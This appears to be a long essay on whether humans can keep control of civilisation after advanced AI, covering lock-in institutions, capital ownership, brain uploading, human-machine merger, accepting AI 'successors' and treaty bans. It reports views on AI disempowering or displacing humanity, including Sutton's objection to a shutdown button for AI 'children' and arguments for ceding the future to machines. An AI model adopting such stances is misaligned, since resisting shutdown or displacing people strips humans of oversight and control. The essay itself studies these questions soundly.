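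The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that AGI-enforced institutions are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects competition to prevail instead. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he gave a 5–10% chance to a stable world power that gets its values mostly wrong, but no figure for one that gets them right.

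### What a falling risk would do

An institution could become this stable in stages. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant power might first invest enough to last a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last a few centuries. If AI greatly speeds up technological and political change, a single lifetime could contain as many wars and shifts of power as several centuries do now, so even a leader who cared only about staying in power for life would have a reason to make the world more stable.

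If this worked, the yearly risk of losing control would fall. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and shrinks steadily, halving every 20 years. Added up forever, the yearly risks total only about 0.29, so the chance of never losing control is roughly *e*<sup>−0.29</sup>, or 75%.

| Time for a 1% yearly risk to halve | Worlds still in control after 300 years | Worlds that never lose control |
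|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% | 86% |
| 20 years | 75% | 75% |
| 50 years | 49% | 48% |
| 100 years | 28% | 23% |
| Never | 5% | None |

A halving time of about 48 years gives even odds. The dispute over premise 2 is therefore largely about whether the risk will fall, and how fast. It also matters whether the risk keeps falling. If it halves every 20 years but stops falling at 0.1%, humans are still in control in about 61% of worlds after 300 years, 30% after 1,000, and eventually none.

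Shulman has argued elsewhere that the risk of extinction or another existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. *Duration of the time of perils* lists some of his reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological attacks, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the resulting nuclear winter. Small local supply chains could recover quickly from disruption.

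These are good reasons to expect people to be safer from sudden death, but weaker reasons to expect them to stay in control. A society immune to plague and famine can still hand over its decisions to machines, and may feel safer doing so.

Economic models have a similar problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will invest more in reducing existential risk. A contribution to the online debate about *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that his model depends on two assumptions, that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so quickly. A pessimist would dispute both. No one has measured how quickly research reduces the risk of losing human control, or whether competition would increase that risk faster.

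Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a society with some fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one, but that state might not include human control. If humans have a 3% chance each year of securing control for good and a 1% chance of losing it for good, they have a 75% chance of eventually securing it. If the two yearly chances are equal, the chance is 50%.

### Could humans live off their capital?

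Some people hope that ownership could protect humans without a world government. Humans own the world's companies, so if AI does all the work, humans could live on the profits.

Ownership may even become more powerful than it is now. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that the best human labour is surprisingly hard to buy with money. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, and for most of its history it had far more money than SpaceX, but SpaceX still got well ahead. An owner who could rent more AI talent would not have this problem.

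Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why fortunes might last after human-level AI. So far, machines have needed people to run them, so extra machines have raised wages and reduced the return on owning machines. This would stop once robots could replace people, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. New entrepreneurs would also stop taking wealth from old families, because the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that the families owned. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who started out richest, saved the most and invested for the longest term.

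Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks that humans would lose their position the way landed aristocrats did. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. The new factories and railways needed huge investments, so the aristocrats should have done very well, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players.

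Millidge gives several reasons. Factories were a new form of capital that grew much faster than land. Aristocrats could not protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. Landlords knew a lot about farming but little about manufacturing, so they could not tell how much rent a factory could afford. Shareholders also have less power over a company than its managers do. Each of these problems would be worse for humans who invested in fast-growing businesses run by AI systems smarter than them.

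Trammell and Patel's figures support the point about buying a share of everything. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and most small investors cannot buy into these firms.

Millidge also argues that even a 1% leak of value to newcomers would eventually dilute the original owners' share of wealth to almost nothing, because newcomers reinvest what they gain. The logic is right, but the result depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose a 1% leak means that human wealth grows only 99% as fast, in percentage terms, as the economy. If humans own everything at the start, their share after the economy has grown by a factor of *G* is *G* to the power of −0.01. The table shows the human share for this leak and two larger ones.

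| Leak | Human share after the economy grows 1,000-fold | After it grows a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

On this reading, humans could tolerate a 1% leak for a very long time. But Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, and a leak of more than half would soon leave humans with very little.

Some commenters on the forum LessWrong replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only surviving families, and mentioned the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A more useful reply from the same discussion is that good, affordable alignment would prevent most of the ways owners lose their wealth. Aristocrats would not have lost out if their share of the industrialists and workers had worked only to enrich them. This fits Trammell and Patel's picture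 of entrepreneurs as property, but it makes ownership depend on solving alignment, as the institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* also do, and alignment remains unsolved.

Owners also need someone to enforce their rights. Duvenaud compares humans in such an economy to kings who once owned everything and became figureheads. He expects the early years to be pleasant, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes after the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again. By then, others may think it decadent for a few dozen humans to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting a small rent forever.

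In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone would expect present property rights to survive superintelligence, let alone cover whole galaxies. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that if AI systems owned property, they would have a reason to leave human owners alone, because seizing human property would make their own less secure. The other 49 American states have the same reason not to amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, which is about a trillion dollars.

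Assadi accepts that this would fail if a single AI outgrew everyone else, or if AI systems cooperated so well that they no longer needed property law. AI systems might also agree to protect only one another's property. He thinks that total expropriation is most likely when a very powerful society suddenly meets a weak one, as when Europeans colonised Tasmania. He put the chance of a sudden, software-driven leap in AI at only 5–10%. But he last edited the essay in January 2026, before METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, and the danger looks greater now.

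The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AI systems would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, though both would be better off at peace. Assadi points out that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, whereas his own argument is meant to work even after human labour is worthless.

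Giving AI systems property may stop them from seizing human wealth, but it also lets them build up their own. As Mowshowitz observes, AI systems that tried to maximise their returns would end up with all the capital even if they respected every human claim. Without property they could not accumulate capital this way, but they would have no stake in the law.

Ownership would also protect some humans far better than others. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42% own no stock. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

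They propose a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries because investors would otherwise move their money. If an investor puts all new money into a low-tax country, having twice as much there as in the high-tax one takes about a decade at a 5% return, but a year at a 100% return.

Trammell and Patel think that voters could still enforce such a tax after their work has lost its value, because people can have power through what they can destroy as well as what they produce. Kulveit, in a response that Mowshowitz endorses, expects humans to lose their useful capacity for violence along with their share of capital. Kulveit seems more likely to be right if governments have AI police and armies, unless people secure their political rights first.

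Ownership therefore protects living standards better than it protects control. Millidge expects people to live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks over decades or even centuries.

### Keeping the power to change course

The main objection to *AGI and Lock-in* is that its methods secure human control only in the loose sense. The institutions that carry out the charter of 2060 could use all of these methods, and would then refuse, for millions of years, the voters who want to build on wild land. The methods also work just as well for bad goals. Digital error correction would preserve a dictator's wishes as accurately as a bill of rights, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

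A weaker authority, meant only to buy time, has critics too. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) criticises MacAskill for wanting a central power that could pause change and limit competition between values.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can be stable against all changes except those its founders approve of, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection. The assembly of 2060 could have given its AI systems one permanent task: to hold fair elections and carry out the results. The systems would resist coups, fraud and drift in their own goals, but would have no say in what people voted for. When nearly everyone voted for towns on the wild land, the institutions would build them. That would be human control in the strict sense, and it could last as long as any other goal. Founders could also put time limits on their decisions.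 Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep humanity's options open. The charter could expire after thirty years unless voters renewed it.

Such an institution would be harder to design than one with a fixed goal. Many safeguards against drift treat a changed judgement as a warning sign, but here the AI systems would have to accept some changes and resist others. They would need a definition of a fair vote that covered how far AI may influence voters, the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise about culture. If voters could not amend that definition, part of the founders' judgement would be permanent, but if they could, a majority might abolish later elections. The founders could forbid abolishing elections and allow all other amendments, as some constitutions do today. But anyone able to found such an institution would already hold most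 of the world's power, and would have to let later voters overrule them.

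## The case for replacing the brain part by part

Permanent institutions and property rights are meant to protect people whose minds stay as they are. The second step of the argument is to change the minds themselves. Moravec proposed this in *After Life*, less from fear of the machines than from disappointment at the thought of missing out. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk.

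Moravec (1994) did not think people had to change to live well. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he expected taxes on robot-run companies to pay everyone a pension, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race", and saw replacement as an option for people who didn't want to retire.

### Why milder changes would not be enough

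Moravec first considered genetic engineering. Engineers could design each new generation of humans with mathematics and simulations, as they now design aircraft, and give them better brains and bodies suited to space. But their bodies would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and is very sensitive to radiation, and their brains would still be made of slow neurons. Robot builders could use any material, including living tissue where it worked best. Moravec therefore concluded that an engineered human would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", limited to what cells can build from DNA.

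Genetic engineering would also do nothing for people already alive, and it would be slow. If the cost of computing kept falling at the rate Moravec expected, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computing by the time a newly designed child had grown up.

The other option was a robot body. Artificial organs already kept many people alive, and Moravec expected them to become better than the originals. Surgeons might eventually move a living brain into a fully artificial body. This would solve most physical problems but leave what he considered the biggest handicap, "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain".

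Unlike the weakness of protein, which matters mainly in space, the slowness of neurons matters everywhere, though how much depends on what people want. People who want to make discoveries alongside the machines have to think about as well as the machines do. People who only want to keep control may not need to, just as shareholders don't need to match their managers. Moravec's case against milder changes is therefore stronger for people who want to make discoveries than for people who want to keep control.

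In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) reached the same conclusion by thinking about ageing and learning. The average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum was still around 115. Chemical processes in cells go wrong at random, in too many ways for any simple repair system to correct them all. To repair larger damage, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where. Many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and check them regularly, but no animal has evolved anything similar.

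Minsky argued that a longer life would not be enough either, because brains learn so slowly. He cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, in which people never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, which would fit on one compact disc.

### Moravec's operation

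Moravec imagined an operation in which a robot surgeon works on a patient who stays awake throughout. Beside the patient is a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program yet.

1. The surgeon opens the skull and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. They map the chemistry of the top few millimetres in three dimensions and record the signals passing among the neurons. The aim is to capture whatever affects how this layer behaves.
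2. The surgeon uses these measurements, along with a thorough understanding of how human brains are built, to write a program that models the layer.
3. The computer runs the model and gives it the same inputs that the living tissue is receiving. The patient and the surgeon compare the two sets of outputs on a screen that highlights any differences, and the surgeon adjusts the model until they match almost perfectly. The model cannot yet affect the brain, so its mistakes do no harm.
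4. The patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the nearby neurons and send the model's output to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's. The patient can press and release it repeatedly, and should notice no difference. This lets the patient check the model as well as the surgeon, and go back to the tissue instantly if something is wrong.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The tissue goes on reacting to signals, but the brain ignores its output. Nothing depends on the tissue any more, so losing it should make no difference.
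6. The surgeon removes the tissue, moves the hand a fraction of a millimetre deeper, and starts on the next layer. Each new model exchanges signals with the earlier models and with the tissue that remains.

Eventually the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and darkness, then wakes up in a new body.

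Gradual replacement is supposed to be safer than scan-and-copy. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes one form of scan-and-copy in which technicians freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. The person consents once, and nobody can compare the copy with the working brain. Moravec's patient consents to each layer separately, knowing what the earlier replacements were like, and a fault should show up while the original tissue is still there. The patient also stays conscious throughout, which is one reason Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest form.

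These safeguards have limits. The patient can go back only until the surgeon removes the tissue. A patient who stopped halfway would have half a brain and a machine in the skull to connect it to the computer. The patient also has no button for the final step, when the old body dies.

The comparison in step 3 covers only the signals that occur during the test. The test might never activate the circuits a patient uses to swim, or to speak a language learned in childhood. It also cannot show whether the model will learn from experience as the tissue would have. Running the model alongside the tissue for a year before it takes over would help, but because layers are replaced one at a time, the operation might then take centuries.

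Small risks also add up over many layers. Suppose the operation involves 200 layers, and each has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed fault. Only about 13% of patients would finish without any faults (0.99^200). If the chance is 0.1% per layer, about 82% would. Minsky thinks the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so not every fault would be serious.

Repeated consent is also weaker than it looks, because the patient gives it with a brain that the surgeon has already partly replaced. If the fiftieth model made patients slightly more trusting, they would be more likely to approve the fifty-first. An independent examiner who had known the patient beforehand might notice the change even if the patient didn't.

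Chalmers describes a version without the sudden ending. Tiny robots enter the brain, and each attaches itself to one neuron and learns to imitate it. Once a robot imitates its neuron well enough, it takes over and moves on to another. It might leave the neuron's connections in place and send the signals to a computer by radio. The process could take hours, months or years, and a patient who spread it over years could live an ordinary life between stages.

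### Adding parts first

Minsky expected people to add to their brains before replacing them. As researchers learned how each region worked, they would find ways to extend it and invent abilities that biology never provided. People might connect these inventions to the brain through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Eventually they would replace every part of the body and brain, which Minsky described as "making ourselves into machines".

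He thought a replacement would not have to copy every detail, because living systems have generally evolved so that each part is unaffected by most of what happens inside the others. Reproducing the important effects each part has on the rest should therefore be enough. Engineers would still need to know how each of the brain's trillions of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, responds to the signals and chemicals around it.

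They would also have to build the parts. Minsky imagined a million construction machines that each made a thousand parts a second. Together they could build a machine with a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. He estimated that the brain has around a hundred trillion synapses, so making one part for each would take about 28 hours.

He also suggested replacing worn-out brain tissue without first copying the information stored in it. Surgeons could implant cells grown from fetal tissue, and the rest of the brain could train them. Any information stored only in the old tissue would be lost. The new cells would be as slow as the old ones, so this would help people live longer but would not help them keep up with machines.

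Minsky did not present any of this as a way to keep control. He disliked thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and called future robots our children. When he informally polled several audiences about living longer, at least three quarters of people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. His scientist friends mostly disagreed, and said they could use many centuries.

### Why keep none of the old brain?

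Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", rather than keep most of the living brain and add a few fast parts.

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, helps to explain why. Suppose a synthetic part works a thousand times faster than the tissue it replaces, and each thought passes through the brain's parts one after another. If living tissue still does a share *t* of the work, measured by the time it took in the original brain, then

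speed-up = 1 / (*t* + (1 − *t*) / 1,000)

| Share of the work that living tissue still does | How much faster the person thinks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

A person with 90% of this work moved to synthetic parts would think only ten times faster. Nearly all the gain comes from replacing the last tenth. Moravec's operation brings no gain until the end, because the computer has to run at the speed of the remaining tissue to stay synchronised with it. Its patients would therefore take almost all the surgical risk before they thought any faster.

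The formula overstates how much slow tissue would hold back a brain, because many parts of the brain work at the same time and some slow tissue could run in the background without delaying a thought. Even a small implant might also have benefits other than speed, such as better memory or judgement. But a mostly biological brain is unlikely to keep up with machines that think a thousand times faster.

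### The current advocates mostly want to add to the brain

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil and Max Hodak are among the best-known people who now talk about merging humans with machines. They use some of the same language as Moravec and Minsky, but they mostly propose adding something to the living brain.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He said that its long-term goal is to improve the "symbiosis" of humans and AI by letting people communicate much more information (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat*). He gave a similar reason in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that symbiosis could achieve "an AI that is better for humanity" (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*).

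*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how Neuralink's first patient received the implant. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads with electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes read signals from nearby neurons, which stay in place.

A better connection would help only if the connection is what slows people down, as it clearly is for a patient who cannot move. But if deliberate thought is as slow as Zheng and Meister's survey suggests, a healthy person with a perfect connection to an AI would still make decisions slowly. The AI might understand more of what the person wanted, which could make it a better assistant, but the person could not keep up with it.

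Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a much looser idea of merging. In *The Merge*, a 2017 essay with the same title as the LIFE story, he wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already begun, since phones were telling people what to do and when. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humans might be only a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

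But a person and a chatbot, however close their friendship, are still separate and can have different goals. Even a complete merger would prevent the conflict Altman describes only if it included every powerful AI.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* applies the strategic argument to human control. It says it is hard to imagine humans keeping a "collective grasp on the world" without further breakthroughs, including "the accelerated fusion of man and machine".

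Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher at Google, has proposed both scan-and-copy and enhancing the living brain and body. On his website, he predicted that by 2030 it would be feasible to send billions of tiny robots through the brain's capillaries to record every detail, so that people could copy the information into a computer. The same robots would also extend the living brain, for instance by producing virtual reality from inside it. In *Human Body Version 2.0*, he expected robots the size of blood cells to let people redesign the digestive system and almost everything else in the body.

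Kurzweil's latest project is a brain interface. In September he became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing particles that people would inhale through the nose and control with a magnetic cap (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The company is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil said that "ultimately we want to merge" the smartphone with the brain, because a separate device slows down people's access to AI.

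Hodak was Neuralink's president before he founded Science Corporation. The company's aim, according to Duke Capital Partners' *Founder Spotlight*, is to "restore and extend life by transcending the limits of biology". In a December 2025 interview, transcribed as *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, he said the brain is the only organ he really cares about, and that the rest of the body could become "swappable parts". Such a body would be close to the robot body that Moravec thought would not be enough.

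Hodak would also add to the brain. He hopes to find out how the two hemispheres produce a single experience. Engineers might then connect a "third hemisphere", which would "redraw the border around the brain", and he thinks this could happen within a decade. Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness* describes an early step, a device that carries living, genetically modified neurons and lets them grow connections into the brain. Hodak imagines using it to add patches of brain tissue already trained to reason, which would make people's decisions better but no faster.

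Hodak would leave the original neurons alone partly for a practical reason. He hopes that if the added cells die, the patient will be back where they started, whereas a failed change to the patient's own neurons could be permanent. According to Arena Magazine, he also worries that replacing human minds with machine versions might improve intelligence while extinguishing consciousness, and that no one could reliably tell if it had.

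People who argue that humans must merge with machines to keep their influence mostly propose brain-computer interfaces. Moravec and Minsky described replacing the whole brain, but they mainly wanted to take part in discoveries or live longer. If Chalmers is right that matching machines means giving up the biological core, interfaces alone won't preserve that influence. They might still lead to replacement, as Minsky expected, because a surgeon who wants to replace tissue first has to record its signals and send signals back. But a company could make excellent interfaces for decades without trying to replace a brain.

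### The strategic argument in premises

The strategic argument for full replacement combines claims from both groups. Its conclusion is that people who want to keep a say in civilisation should gradually replace their brains. Some of its premises are empirical, so evidence could support or refute them, while others are philosophical and depend on what minds and persons are, or on what people should value.

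| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who think much more slowly than machines will lose control of civilisation | Empirical | Slow humans keep directing fast machines for centuries |
| No change that keeps living neurons at the core of the mind can close the gap | Empirical | People with interfaces or engineered brains keep up |
| Synthetic parts can do everything that brain tissue does for the rest of the brain | Empirical | Neurons do something important that no device can measure or imitate |
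| Consciousness survives when they do | Philosophical | A good argument that consciousness needs living tissue |
| The person survives the replacement of the whole brain | Philosophical | A good argument that a person cannot outlive their brain |
| People can finish the process before human control is gone | Empirical | Control ends first, or the technology takes too long |
| The new minds can improve enough to keep a place among machines | Empirical | Machines with no human past still outcompete them |
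| The people who chose replacement are still there after those improvements | Philosophical | A good argument that the improvements turn them into someone else |
| Taking part is worth the risks and the changes | Philosophical | Good reasons to prefer a comfortable retirement, or to value human biology for itself |

The argument assumes that synthetic parts can do what neurons do. This premise is easy to overlook because Moravec's patient sees the two sets of signals match. Chalmers points out that a computer could not imitate a neuron perfectly if the neuron's behaviour were impossible to compute. Researchers could test the premise on animals long before anyone offered the operation to people. For example, they could replace part of a mouse's visual system and check whether it still found its way through a maze, though this would not settle whether the mouse was still conscious.

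Moravec's own predictions cast doubt on the premise that people would survive their later improvements. He began by asking whether "you and I, personally" could share in the future. But he expected people to change themselves a great deal once they thought faster. They would first make themselves slower to get bored, then expand their memories. They would also have an overwhelming incentive to replace their own skills and knowledge when they found that others had better. In the long run, he predicted, they would remember mostly other people's experiences, and "concepts of life, death, and identity will lose their present meaning".

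That incentive resembles the competitive pressure on Assadi's digital minds. Even if a careful operation preserved someone's mind perfectly, that person might later trade most of it away. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul if it happened one part at a time, with each stage psychologically continuous with the last. On a stricter view, replacement would only delay the person's disappearance, and the result would be hard to distinguish from a world in which machines had simply taken our place. Moravec was content with either description. He wrote that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

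## Other responses: accepting AI successors, or staying biological and limiting AI

Moravec thought humanity could be satisfied with having produced a worthy successor. If he was right, nobody needs to have their brain replaced, because machines can inherit civilisation without containing any particular person's mind. Some people now welcome that prospect. Others dislike it so much that they want governments to stop companies from building the machines, so that people can stay as they are.

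### AI systems as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argued for accepting successors in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He thinks people fear AI because they evolved an instinct to fear strange and powerful rivals. But rivals exist at the same time, and human-level AI does not exist yet. Hanson considers it a descendant because people will create it, and he argues that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones.

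Hanson means this literally. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever in that person shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. By that definition, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AI systems to fit into human society, so they are giving these systems human tendencies such as friendship, inquiry and a regard for law. Those systems will help build the next ones and will pass these tendencies on to them.

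Hanson compares AI to people who settle in space. Space is much bigger than Earth, so the settlers would eventually dominate, and a cautious person might propose that nobody ever leave. Hanson thinks such a ban would be a mistake, because until someone leaves, the future settlers are our descendants just as much as the future people of Earth are. He allows one exception: people who expect their own descendants to do worse than others in space have some reason to object. This exception matters more than he suggests, because if machines do every job better than humans, almost everyone can expect their biological descendants to do badly.

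Hanson does not expect humans to stay in charge, so he accepts premise 2. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth and will probably not be very similar to us. Hanson could also accept half of premise 3, that it matters whether civilisation continues to include people now living or their descendants. But he would deny that anyone has to change their brain for this, because he would count AI systems as descendants, and they will take part anyway.

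Other people in AI hold similar views. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025. Sutton compared AI systems to children, and asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, published by Vox in May 2026, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor". When one speaker suggested that AI could just be a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

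### Does descent give anyone a reason to care?

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, argues that Hanson confuses genetic inheritance with the inheritance of memes, the ideas and habits that spread from person to person. AI systems will inherit many human memes but no human DNA, so one lineage could flourish while the other died out. People who resist AI are therefore not making an evolutionary mistake, because one of their lineages is competing with the other.

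The blog's author thinks this competition has already begun, and blames it for falling birth rates. Time and money that people spend on learning and spreading ideas cannot also go into raising children. People now get most of their ideas from outside the family, so an idea can spread widely even if the people who hold it have few children.

Hanson answers the point about DNA in a later essay, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* He says "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, which covers anything that tends to cause similar things with the same tendency. Evolution through DNA is a special case. He accepts that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically the kicker's descendants, though not very valuable ones, because they share few features with the kicker and soon stop moving.

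He then says the descendants that most deserve help are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread in many different circumstances. He thinks advanced AI would do well by these standards. But AI that displaced human children would do badly on harm to other descendants, which is what his critics worry about.

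Hanson's definition also leaves the main objection unanswered. Readers of the essay pointed out that people care about particular people, and about humanity because of what humans have in common, but rarely about descendants as such. Selection may explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't determine what anyone should love. A couple who choose not to have children are not making a mistake just because selection works against their choice. The more things he counts as descendants, the less reason there is to think people's feelings about their children should extend to all of them.

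A better defence of accepting AI successors is that people already accept great change in their biological descendants. Humans ten thousand years from now may share few of our values. One reader of *Alignment and succession*, an essay against replacing humanity, felt no more attachment to those humans than to a civilisation of AI systems. The essay argues that people are entitled to protect themselves and their lineage without proving that they are the best inhabitants of the universe. That seems reasonable, although another reader pointed out that AI systems could claim the same right.

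### If the successors are a mistake

*Alignment and succession* distinguishes a future in which humans no longer make the decisions from one in which no humans or other living things are left to experience anything. Someone could accept rule by AI but insist that people still exist. Hanson's argument does not require people to survive, so a mistake could do much more harm.

The worst case is that the successors are not conscious. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls simply ceding the future to machines the worst possible response to advanced AI. He argues that if there were no humans, and no other conscious beings whose experience mattered to us, nothing of value would be happening. Accepting successors does not require premise 5, because no particular person has to survive, but it still requires something close to premise 4. If consciousness depends on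 living tissue, the successors would be no more conscious than patients whose brain replacement had failed, and there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

Even conscious successors might treat people badly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks examines the hope that wiser machines would be more moral. That hope is justified only if moral claims can be true, reasoning can discover which ones are, and the true ones are good for humans when AI systems apply them. A machine that reached something like Kant's ethics would treat every reasoning being, including humans, as an end. But philosophers do not agree on which moral code is best, and Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all these assumptions.

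Hanson was also confident partly because he expected slow progress. In 2023 he wrote that AI was at least decades away from replacing humans at most job tasks, and that developers monitored and tested AI agents closely. Slow progress would give people time to see what kind of successors they were producing, but if the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in November are right, they will have very little time to do so.

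Competition could hand control to AI successors without any agreement between states. Making sure that those successors were worthy would take almost as much agreement as a ban. Someone would have to decide what counts as worthy and stop everyone from deploying unworthy machines first, since a race would favor the most competitive machines, whether or not they were worthy. Chin and colleagues worry about the idea of accepting successors at all, because a movement that persuaded people to let AI set humanity's goals would end human control without any machine having to take it.

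### A ban on more powerful AI

In a January essay, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who runs the nonprofit Evitable, called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (Krueger, 2026). He expected AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in about five years unless governments changed course. He thought humanity could then die out quickly because of a rogue AI, or more slowly through the gradual disempowerment that he and Kulveit had written about. In his view, extinction could be more likely than not, and milder measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

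Krueger thinks competition might push people into replacing their brains. In two interviews with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he described a world where people who let AI make their decisions get richer than those who don't, although the AI then has the power. The same pressure would lead people to merge with machines. They might keep their brains at first, then ask a few years later, "Why do we not just replace the whole brain?" If he is right, someone who replaces their brain to keep up is giving in to the competition that the second step is supposed to help people survive.

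Krueger compared three policies. Governments could let people use AI however they like, and hope that the systems are sufficiently aligned and that competing incentives balance out. They could require humans to make the important decisions, but AI is software that people can copy, so officials would have to watch what everyone did with every computer. Krueger prefers the third policy, which is to get rid of the large AI data centres, the recent chips and the advanced methods for making them. People would keep their phones and laptops. He told Canadian MPs that such a ban is feasible because the supply chain for advanced chips is extremely concentrated.

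This response denies premise 1. Krueger agrees that people would lose control after superintelligence arrives, but thinks they can choose not to build it. If they make that choice and he is wrong about the danger, the world loses any gains AI would have brought in medicine and living standards, and some people die of diseases it would have cured. Mattila mainly worries that a ban would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private companies. He thinks those who want to restrict basic freedoms should first show that the catastrophe is plausible.

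The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would halt AI development until it can proceed safely (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AI could help governments oppress people, but think humanity could probably survive that, whereas permanent disempowerment by AI would plausibly lead to extinction. This is a good reason to prefer a mistaken ban to a mistaken race, but less reason to assume that governments would give up their new powers once the danger had passed.

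### Would states agree, and for how long?

A ban needs strong coordination between states, which is one of Assadi's three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that any government that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. Even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them.

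Governments would not need to be certain of disaster to reason this way. Suppose a government thinks superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs it *L*, and otherwise brings it a gain *G*. It should prefer a reliable ban if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the disaster would be ten times as bad as the gain is good, a ban is better whenever *p* is above about 9%. But the ban has to be reliable. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has to weigh the risk of disaster against the risk of losing to that rival, and may decide to race even if it would prefer that everyone stop.

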